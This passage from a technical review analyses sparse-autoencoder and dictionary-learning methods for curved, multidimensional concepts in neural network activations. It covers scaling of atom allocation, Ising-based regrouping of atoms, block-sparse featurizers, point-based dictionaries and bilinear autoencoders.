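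Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case where only the most common concept was curved and α was 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million atoms found only 3 million concepts. These figures fit a β of about 0.05, at which the hundred-millionth atom on the curved concept reduces the loss about as much as an atom for the three-millionth concept would.

What should β be? The following estimate is this report's own. If mᵢ atoms cover a D-dimensional sphere evenly, the distance between neighbours shrinks as mᵢ^(−1/D). The excess cost of using an atom that is slightly off grows as the square of that distance, so it falls roughly as

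mᵢ^(−2/D).

For a circle, this gives the inverse square that the L1 formula in the previous section implies. Putting β = 2/D into the budgeting problem with one curved concept and 100 million atoms gives the following.

| D | β | Atoms on the curved concept | Other concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13,000 | nearly 100 million |
| 2 | 1 | 1 million | 99 million |
| 4 | 0.5 | 39 million | 61 million |
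| 7 | 0.29 | 85 million | 15 million |

Higher-dimensional surfaces are therefore the greater risk. The curved concepts researchers have examined most closely, such as weekdays, years and colours, have one or two dimensions, and a single such concept could waste thousands of atoms without displacing many others.

Michaud and colleagues measured a smaller slope, about 0.05, for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. The slope is smaller at least partly because they measured the total loss, which includes an L1 penalty that remains however many atoms there are. This constant flattens the measured slope but doesn't affect the best allocation.

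The danger largely disappears if tiling stops early, as it did in their experiments once the distance from the centre varied. In the budgeting model, a concept whose tiling stops early uses only a few atoms, so the rest remain available for other concepts.

The value of α is just as uncertain. In two public autoencoders for Gemma, atom frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 and −0.74, from which Michaud and colleagues estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative. Any positive β would then be above the threshold, and the number of concepts discovered would grow in proportion to dictionary size. Atom frequencies may differ from concept frequencies, though, and tiling would add to the difference by dividing a common concept among many rarer atoms.

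### Curvature and scaling across layers

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of curvature in 844 public JumpReLU autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they fitted the rate at which error falls as the dictionary grows. Error usually falls slowly. For example, with Gao and colleagues' exponent of 0.181 for one layer of a GPT-4 model, ten times as many atoms reduce the error by about a third.

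They then estimated the geometry of each layer from separate activations, measuring curvature as how far a neighbourhood of activations departs from a flat approximation. More curved layers improved more slowly. In the 9-billion-parameter model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the rate of improvement, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%.

Dimension and curvature both change with depth, so anything else that changes with depth could produce the correlation. To check, Zaher and colleagues predicted the rates in blocks of consecutive layers that they had left out of the fit. Together, the two properties explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any curve based on depth alone.

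Most layers had only two dictionary sizes available, so the fit can't separate a slow rate of improvement from an error that no dictionary removes. Zaher and colleagues therefore trained TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Among surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in the rate of improvement, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest size, 4,096 atoms, and dimension explained 23%. These results support the idea that dimension sets the rate, which underlies the m^(−2/D) estimate. They also suggest that curvature slows improvement in Gemma mainly by leaving more error.

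These results describe whole layers rather than individual concepts. Sums of different sets of straight concepts form flat pieces that meet at angles, so a neighbourhood that spans several pieces would depart from a flat approximation even if no concept were curved. Some of the measured curvature may therefore come from ordinary sparse combinations, and it cannot be used to count curved concepts.

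### Choosing m and k

The number of atoms a dictionary needs to reach a rare concept depends on how quickly concept frequency falls with rank. If each discovered concept gets one atom, reaching concepts ten times rarer takes about five times as many atoms when frequency falls as rank to the power −1.5, and about 22 times as many when the power is −0.74.

Enlarging the dictionary without raising k can produce more specific atoms but no general ones. In the example with pets, three atoms can't represent "pet" and "cat" separately if only one may be active. Peng and colleagues also found in simulations that setting k far below the true value distorts atoms' activity more than their directions. Atoms in dictionaries of different sizes still pointed the same way but were active on different inputs.

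Setting k too high causes its own errors. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with known shapes, surplus active atoms split the shapes into fragments. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 512-atom Gemini dictionary with k = 128 and left the larger dictionaries unchanged, the share of its atoms that persisted fell from 59% to 43%. This result supports raising k along with m, although a larger k also puts the code further outside the classical recovery guarantees.

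Since nobody knows the true K, one proposal is to choose the k that makes the atoms most nearly orthogonal. Peng and colleagues attribute this idea to Chanin and co-workers, who found that a wrong k produces correlated atoms. In the Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine similarity among the atoms for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.14 at 32,768 atoms to 0.01 at 131,072. But k also doubled, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the drop. The rule could also mislead on curved concepts, because neighbouring days or colours should have similar directions.

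### Measurements that would separate the accounts

Matching atoms between dictionaries by direction is a weak test of whether they persist. If four atoms on a circle become 24, each of the original four still has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so it would count as persistent. But for a rare circular concept, the coefficients that measure the activity of the old atom and its new match have a correlation of only about 0.5, according to this report's own calculation, which assumes exact two-atom codes. The 60–66% of atoms that Peng and colleagues matched by activity are therefore better evidence for their theory than the 69–73% they matched by direction.

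Looking for atoms with very similar neighbours has the opposite weakness, because it can miss tiling. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary of about 262,000 atoms, every atom with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity had a dead neighbour. This is evidence against dense tiling of curves. But 10,000 atoms spread evenly over a seven-dimensional sphere would be roughly 35 degrees from their nearest neighbours, a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the test could miss the surfaces that would absorb the most atoms.

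A more direct test would be to train dictionaries of increasing size, with the same k and several seeds, and count the atoms that respond to a known concept such as dates or colours. Under the first account, the count should level off while atoms for rarer concepts appear elsewhere. Under the second, it should keep growing as each atom covers a smaller range. Peng and colleagues showed that the coefficients of twelve month-related atoms reproduce a curve through the days of the year, but they chose the atoms by inspection from one dictionary. Since each atom covers part of the year, the twelve could be separate concepts or tiles.

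Measuring how much the distance from the centre varies in real curved concepts would also help. In Michaud and colleagues' toy data, it varied fourfold. After Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of context, their weekday activations scattered by only 0.23 times the circle's radius. Even that much variation might matter for a ReLU encoder, because if distances range from 0.77 to 1.23, an atom that responds at the shortest distance must be active over at least 102 degrees at the longest. TopK encoders like those of Peng and colleagues have no such limit.

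## Dictionaries built from subspaces, points and surfaces

When a dictionary breaks the circle of weekdays into pieces, researchers have tried both putting the pieces back together after training and training a dictionary whose units are larger than single directions.

### Regrouping atoms after training

The simplest way to regroup atoms is to cluster those that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find their circles. But atoms that belong to the same concept don't have to point in similar directions. Two atoms that serve as axes of a plane are at right angles, and two tiles on opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group atoms by when they are active.

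Counting how often two atoms are active together isn't enough, because very common atoms are active alongside everything, and two atoms may coincide only because each tends to accompany a third. To allow for this, Bhalla and colleagues reduce each code to on-off states, with sᵢ = 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

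p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how common atom i is. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two atoms, given the states of all the others. Switching atom j on adds 4Jᵢⱼ to the log-odds that atom i is active, so a coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by 7.4.

The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a concept. If the same few atoms act as axes at every point of a curve, they are active together and their couplings are mostly positive. If the SAE has shattered the curve, one active atom rules out the others, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The clustering uses absolute values, so it groups two atoms with a strong negative coupling just as it would two with an equally strong positive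 one.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms from SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity between atoms did not. However, the probability that one atom is active given that another is active worked about as well as the couplings and takes far less computation, since a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million couplings.

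On an SAE of that size, the full procedure found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for that tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The best way to see a concept's shape was to project the activations onto the span of the group's atoms rather than plot the coefficients.

With TopK autoencoders, the data can't determine whether the couplings are positive or negative overall, because TopK allows only patterns with exactly k active atoms. With four atoms and k = 2, for example, every allowed pattern has two matching pairs (both on or both off) and four differing pairs. Adding the same number to every coupling therefore changes every pattern's score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A coupling of zero also doesn't guarantee that two atoms are independent given the others, since that requires every on-off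 pattern to have some chance of occurring.

The fitting method makes this worse because it predicts each atom's state from all the others. When the number of active atoms is fixed at k, this prediction can be perfect, since an atom must be off if k others are active. Uniformly negative couplings encode that rule, and only the penalty on large couplings limits their size. A captured concept could therefore look more shattered than it is.

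These two arguments are this report's inferences, and the size of the distortion is unknown. The method still found clean groups in Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data, where the SAEs used TopK. The Llama groups came from a BatchTopK autoencoder, which fixes only the total number of active latents across a batch, so the problem should be milder there.

Correlated concepts are a more basic difficulty. If French texts often mention Paris, the atoms for the two concepts are correlated, and a method that uses only their activity may merge them. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured the effect of correlation on two other grouping methods, using artificial data. The better method raised the average share of a concept's variance that the SAE recovered from 0.36 to 0.65 when the concepts were independent, but only to 0.59 when they were correlated.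 The other method's score fell from 0.60 with independent concepts to 0.41 with correlated ones. They had also tried Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models, without much success.

### A penalty on whole blocks

Fel and colleagues build the groups into the dictionary from the start. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the atoms into G blocks of b atoms each. At most ℓ blocks are active for a given activation, but the coefficients inside an active block can take any values, including negative ones. The dictionary therefore has m = Gb atoms, of which at most k = ℓb are active at once.

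The penalty follows from the same kind of argument as the L0 penalty on single atoms:

1. Assume that the atoms within a block are at right angles, and that each block is inactive with probability 1 − π. When it is active, draw its b coefficients uniformly from a ball of radius R, whose volume is V.
2. Each active block then multiplies the prior by π/V, where an inactive one would have multiplied it by 1 − π.
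3. Combine this with Gaussian noise of variance σ² and take logarithms as before. The most probable code minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ₀ × (number of active blocks), where λ₀ = 2σ² log(V(1 − π)/π).

When b = 1, V is 2R and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table uses the same values as the earlier example (σ = 0.5, R = 5 and π = 0.01).

| Block size b | Volume V | Penalty for one active block | Penalty for b separate atoms |
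|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 79 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 524 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

A concept that needs two coordinates at once therefore incurs a smaller penalty when represented with one block than with two separate atoms. Once the block is active, the penalty doesn't depend on where in the block the activation lies, so dividing a circle into arcs doesn't lower it.

Fel and colleagues add that larger blocks are penalized more, so a concept gets extra dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough. But whether the penalty grows with block size depends on the units of the activations. Dividing every activation by ten changes nothing of substance, but it reduces R to 0.5, so the volume shrinks as b grows and a block of three gets a smaller penalty than a single atom. The derivation justifies counting blocks but doesn't determine how large they should be.

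You also can't identify the individual atoms in a block from the data. Rotating them within the space they span, and rotating the coefficients to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor the length of the block's code. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies blocks to models that control robots, makes the same point. Only the space is meaningful, so anyone interpreting a block has to choose axes for it. Fel and colleagues use the principal components of the block's contributions.

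### Three ways to select blocks

Finding the best set of blocks is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, each with a linear encoder that works in a single pass.

- The vanilla version learns the encoder and decoder separately and keeps the ℓ blocks whose codes have the largest L2 norm.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but it keeps the atoms in each block at right angles and uses the transposed dictionary as its encoder, multiplied by one learned number. Training drifts away from the right angles, so the algorithm restores them every 20 steps.
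- The group lasso version adds up the L2 norms of the blocks' codes and uses this sum as a penalty. Its encoder applies block soft-thresholding with a learned threshold θ for each block.

Block soft-thresholding replaces a block's encoder output u with

max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0) · u.

For example, with θ = 1, the block rule shrinks the output (3, 4), which has length 5, to (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 and the same direction. Ordinary soft thresholding would subtract 1 from each entry and give (2, 3), which points in a slightly different direction. On a circle, both rules make the concept look weaker, but only ordinary soft thresholding changes its angle. The output (0.6, 0.6) has length 0.85, which is less than θ, so the block rule sets both entries to zero.

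### Recovering known shapes

In the test on sums of known shapes described earlier, all three versions of Fel and colleagues' featurizer far outperformed a TopK autoencoder. Their average R² values ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 that an ideal decomposition reached.

They also tested SMIXAE, a method by Francel (2026) that has multidimensional units but applies a ReLU to their codes. It scored 0.71. When they allowed negative coefficients and selected units by the length of their codes, the score rose to 0.85. This is evidence that the sign restriction and the selection rule matter, and that multidimensional units aren't enough by themselves.

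### How many dimensions a concept needs

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so block size can't be chosen by reconstruction error. Fel and colleagues instead estimate description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total has four parts: the bits that encode which blocks are active, their coefficients, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits that encode the dictionary.

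Blocks most reduce the number of bits needed to identify which atoms are active. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three atoms, naming the same 48 atoms individually out of 12,288 would take about 449 bits.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the vision model DINOv3 and allowed an error of 20% of the variance, because larger errors began to harm classification and segmentation. Blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions for the Grassmannian version, and blocks of one to three did for the vanilla version. The minima were shallow, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular number.

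The comparison also favours blocks because the number of blocks stays fixed along each curve while the block size grows, so a dictionary with b = 3 has three times as many atoms as the one with b = 1. Keeping the number of atoms fixed would be a stricter test.

A second analysis used the stable rank to measure how much of its space each block uses. The stable rank is 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction, and b if it is spread evenly over all b directions. The average levelled off between two and four, even in blocks of 16. Fel and colleagues conclude that the average concept in DINOv3 has about three dimensions.

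A block can have variance in more dimensions than its stable rank suggests. In one block for curves in the vision model InceptionV1, 59% of the variance is in one pair of dimensions, 18% in another and 12% in a third. These three pairs can span six dimensions, but the block's stable rank is at most 3.4.

### Curves, shadows and pretzels

InceptionV1 is a good test because researchers had already found neurons in it that each detect curved lines at a narrow range of orientations. SAE atoms fill most of the gaps between these neurons, but each atom still covers only part of the full circle of orientations, whereas a single Grassmannian block is active at every orientation.

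As a curved line rotates once, the block's contribution traces a closed path. Fel and colleagues split this path into components that repeat once, twice or three times per rotation, which account for the three shares of variance just given. The second component is the same after the line turns 180 degrees, which helps explain why some of the known neurons respond equally to both orientations. When they replaced the faster components with noise of the same total strength, each of those components held only about 0.04% of the variance, so the block had not created them.

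To look for lighting in DINOv3, they rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving sun and ranked the blocks by how closely each followed the light. One block tracked the brightness of the scene and another the amount of shadow, whichever object was in view. Since they searched for the best match, the result shows that such blocks exist, but not that lighting always has its own block.

Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single atoms did. Part of this advantage comes from the test, because the researchers used labelled images to choose the best direction within each block for each class, whereas a single atom has only one direction. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about objects earlier, while training the blocks.

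The only interventions were in the image generator SDXL. Fel and colleagues prompted it for a pretzel, then held the pretzel block at a chosen value for four generation steps. Different values gave different kinds of pretzel, and nearby values gave similar images. The method also worked for hats, men and coffee, but they didn't measure how often this steering succeeds.

### An independent test of stability

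Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian version on their own artificial data, with 64 straight concepts and 64 curved ones in 128 dimensions. Together the concepts need at least 192 dimensions, so they are in superposition. The featurizer had 256 blocks of three atoms. Four concepts were active at a time and the featurizer used four blocks at a time, so the data should suit it very well.

Its average R² was 0.77, well above the 0.65 of the best regrouped SAE but well below Fel and colleagues' figures, which came from different data. Correlations between concepts made no difference. That is an advantage over regrouping, and it arises because block sparsity doesn't have to infer the groups from the co-occurrence of atoms.

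The dictionaries were fairly consistent across ten random seeds. Blocks from two runs matched almost one to one, and straight lines, helices and tori nearly always had a block each. Other shapes had a single block in some runs and were split between two in others. Every concept had a single block in at least one run.

When two blocks share a shape, they usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of its space, rather than tiling the shape by covering different regions. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks began to specialise in the same concept at about the same time, then moved apart. They say they don't fully understand why. Reducing the number of blocks to 128, one for each concept, didn't help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every concept split.

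Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes similar blocks compete:

1. Go through the blocks from the largest code to the smallest.
2. Skip a block if its space overlaps too much with that of a block already selected, and record a win for the selected one.
3. Stop when there are ℓ blocks.
4. If two blocks later become very similar, let the one with more wins exclude the other permanently.

This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the correlated data. But the thresholds came from observing blocks on the same kind of data. If two real concepts have overlapping spaces and occur together, the rule would wrongly suppress one of them.

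Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three atoms, since a straight concept needs fewer than three. When all blocks were the same size, up to three straight concepts had shared a block. The mixture failed under all four selection rules they tested. Keeping the largest codes selected three-atom blocks too often, and correcting for size selected one-atom blocks too often. By their measurements, matching each concept to a block of the right size would have lowered the loss, but training didn't reach that arrangement. Moving a concept out of a block it has settled in raises the loss for a long time.

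In DINOv3 and the vision model CLIP, most concepts were split among several blocks, so the researchers had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a concept.

### A flat space around the curve

Even a block that works perfectly finds only the flat space that contains a curve. If a block has learned the plane of the weekday circle, for example, its two coefficients can describe any point in that plane, including the centre and points far outside the circle. The training loss would be the same if the weekdays filled a disc, so you have to plot the coefficients afterwards to see that the weekdays form a circle.

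Steering can also keep an activation inside the block but move it off the curve. To avoid this in SDXL, Fel and colleagues fitted a flexible grid to the coefficients that real activations produced, and moved along the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their weekday curve in a similar way. The block makes the fitting easier by reducing thousands of dimensions to a few.

Block sparsity also doesn't distinguish a circle from two unrelated straight concepts. If "French" and "dog" shared a block, every combination of the two would fit in its plane. Engels and colleagues' test for whether a representation splits into independent parts would help separate these cases, but it isn't part of block sparsity.

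The length of a block's code is an imperfect measure of whether a concept is present. It works for a circle centered on the origin, where every point is the same distance from it. On a line or disc that passes through the origin, points near the origin have short codes and may not be selected. In the DINOv3 lighting block, the length followed brightness, so it measured the concept's value instead of its presence.

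### Dictionaries of points

The atoms in a dictionary can also be points in activation space, as in SpaDE, the alternative by Hindupur and colleagues that did well on separate clusters. Its encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each learned point and multiplies it by a negative number to get a score. It then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. With a multiplier of −1, squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 give scores of −0.2, −0.5 and −2, and a code of (0.65, 0.35, 0).

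The number of active points can vary. In the experiment with clusters of different dimensions, one choice of settings led SpaDE to use almost exactly as many atoms for each cluster as the cluster had dimensions. Many points spread along a curve could also follow its bends, which a flat block can't do.

Learned points, called landmarks, fail to separate concepts when each activation is a sum of several. If each activation is the sum of one point from each of two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, the activations form a doughnut-like surface, and the landmarks spread over it. Each landmark then stands for a combination, such as "Monday and red", rather than "Monday" alone.

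Bhalla and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Suppose two concepts lie on surfaces M₁ and M₂ in perpendicular flat spaces, every point of M₂ is at least δ from the origin, and every landmark is within ε of the joint surface. Then every landmark is at least δ − ε from M₁:

1. Write the landmark as p₁ + p₂ + r, where p₁ is on M₁, p₂ is on M₂ and r is an error of length at most ε.
2. Subtract any point of M₁ and look only at the part of the result in the second flat space. Everything from M₁ disappears, leaving p₂ plus part of r.
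3. This has a length of at least δ − ε, and the full distance can't be shorter.

In the example, δ is 1, so accurate landmarks lie about a full radius away from either circle. A point-based dictionary also needs a landmark for each combination of positions. With 24 positions on each of two circles, that takes 24 × 24 = 576 landmarks, while a direction-based dictionary needs 48 atoms. With four circles, the numbers are 331,776 and 96.

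The lemma doesn't rule out recovering the separate circles. If you already knew the two planes, you could project the landmarks onto each of them. But the dictionary was supposed to find those planes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest giving each concept its own set of landmarks and adding the results, but leave this to future work.

Mixtures of factor analysers have a similar limitation. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran et al., 2026) uses them to divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which activations vary. The model assumes that every activation comes from one region. If two regions get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, these are the probabilities that each region produced the activation, and they don't mean that two concepts are present.

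On Fel and colleagues' sums of shapes, this method scored an R² of only 0.38. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised the score to 0.88, so the regions had still learned useful spaces. Fel and colleagues call this sum a heuristic because it no longer corresponds to a coherent statistical model.

Results on Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion. In Bhalla and colleagues' activations, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance and the mixture about 55%, while all their ordinary SAEs explained at least 84%. Points and regions suit inputs that belong to one category at a time, as they do in Hindupur and colleagues' clusters.

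### Detecting surfaces with quadratic functions

For each atom, an ordinary encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The bilinear autoencoders in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) instead compute a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries. The simplest case is (w·x)², which is small near a plane through the origin and large far from it on either side.

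Sums of squares can detect curved shapes. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane of a circle of radius r, then

(w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² = r²

at every point of the circle. One function therefore responds equally to all seven weekdays, which no single direction in the plane can do. It can also distinguish the circle from its centre. To find out which day it is, you project the activation onto w₁ and w₂. Subtracting the squares instead gives a function that is high when the first direction is strong and the second is weak.

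Dooms and colleagues train these functions, called latents, to reconstruct xxᵀ, the table of all products of pairs of x's entries, instead of x. They use algebraic shortcuts to avoid writing out the table, which would have about a million entries for n = 1,024. The sparsity penalty uses the ratio of each latent's L1 and L2 norms across many inputs, after subtracting a learned offset. Multiplying a latent's values by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so the penalty doesn't shrink the values as an L1 penalty usually does.

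The composite version, the most useful for interpretation, builds every latent from a shared pool of squares and allows only 0.1% of the possible links between latents and squares. Training determines how many squares each latent gets, which offers a way to avoid the fixed block size that Jerpelea and Ananthram struggled with.

On the language model Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), composite latents reconstructed the products better than single squares did at every layer tested, as you would expect from a more flexible model. The more informative result is that five dimensions captured most of the variation in most composite latents, even though training allowed more. Examples include latents for years, references to the United States, and the word "for" in "for example" as opposed to its other uses.

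Dooms and colleagues also prove that, for random activations in many dimensions, a squared inner product exceeds a given threshold exponentially less often than an ordinary one. But the same threshold is stricter for the square, since a squared value of ½ requires an inner product of about ±0.71. If both functions switch on at the same distance from the plane where the inner product is zero, the square is active twice as often, because it responds on both sides.

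Using products has two drawbacks. The first is that x and −x have the same products, so the autoencoder can't distinguish an activation from its opposite. A concept with two poles then needs one atom instead of two, but the code doesn't show which pole is present. Dooms and colleagues present this symmetry as an advantage for concepts that really are two-sided.

The second drawback is that sums become more complicated. If an activation is p₁ + p₂, its table of products contains one part for each concept and another that mixes them, p₁p₂ᵀ + p₂p₁ᵀ. Four active concepts give four separate parts and six mixed ones. A sparse sum of concepts therefore isn't necessarily a sparse sum of quadratic latents, and some latents may represent pairs of concepts that occur together.

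These dictionaries are no more stable than ordinary ones. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, although the overall structure they captured agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues saw a similar contrast in SAEs. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing a latent changes the language model's behaviour.

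### The assumptions that remain

Blocks and regrouped atoms both depend on the assumption that concepts combine by addition. If one concept rotated the plane of another, no fixed block could contain that plane. The assumption looks reasonable for weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found that the surrounding text mostly shifts the weekday circle without rotating it. Nobody has shown this for most other concepts.

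These methods also need each concept to fit in a flat space with few dimensions. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters spans about six dimensions, and the helix for numbers spans eight. A dictionary of three-atom blocks would have to split each curve across two or three blocks, even though a single number gives the position on either curve.

Larger blocks would hold these curves, but they make it easier for unrelated straight concepts to share a block. They also take up more dimensions, and the active concepts can be kept fully apart only if ℓb is no more than n. With n = 768 dimensions and ℓ = 64 active blocks, the block size b can't exceed 12.

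Fel and colleagues' results come from vision models, where neighbouring patches often show the same object and lighting. They suspect that blocks applied directly to language or video would be mismatched to the data, as ordinary SAEs are to curved concepts, because activations in those domains also depend on what came before. A method for language might have to model that dependence as well as the shape of each concept.
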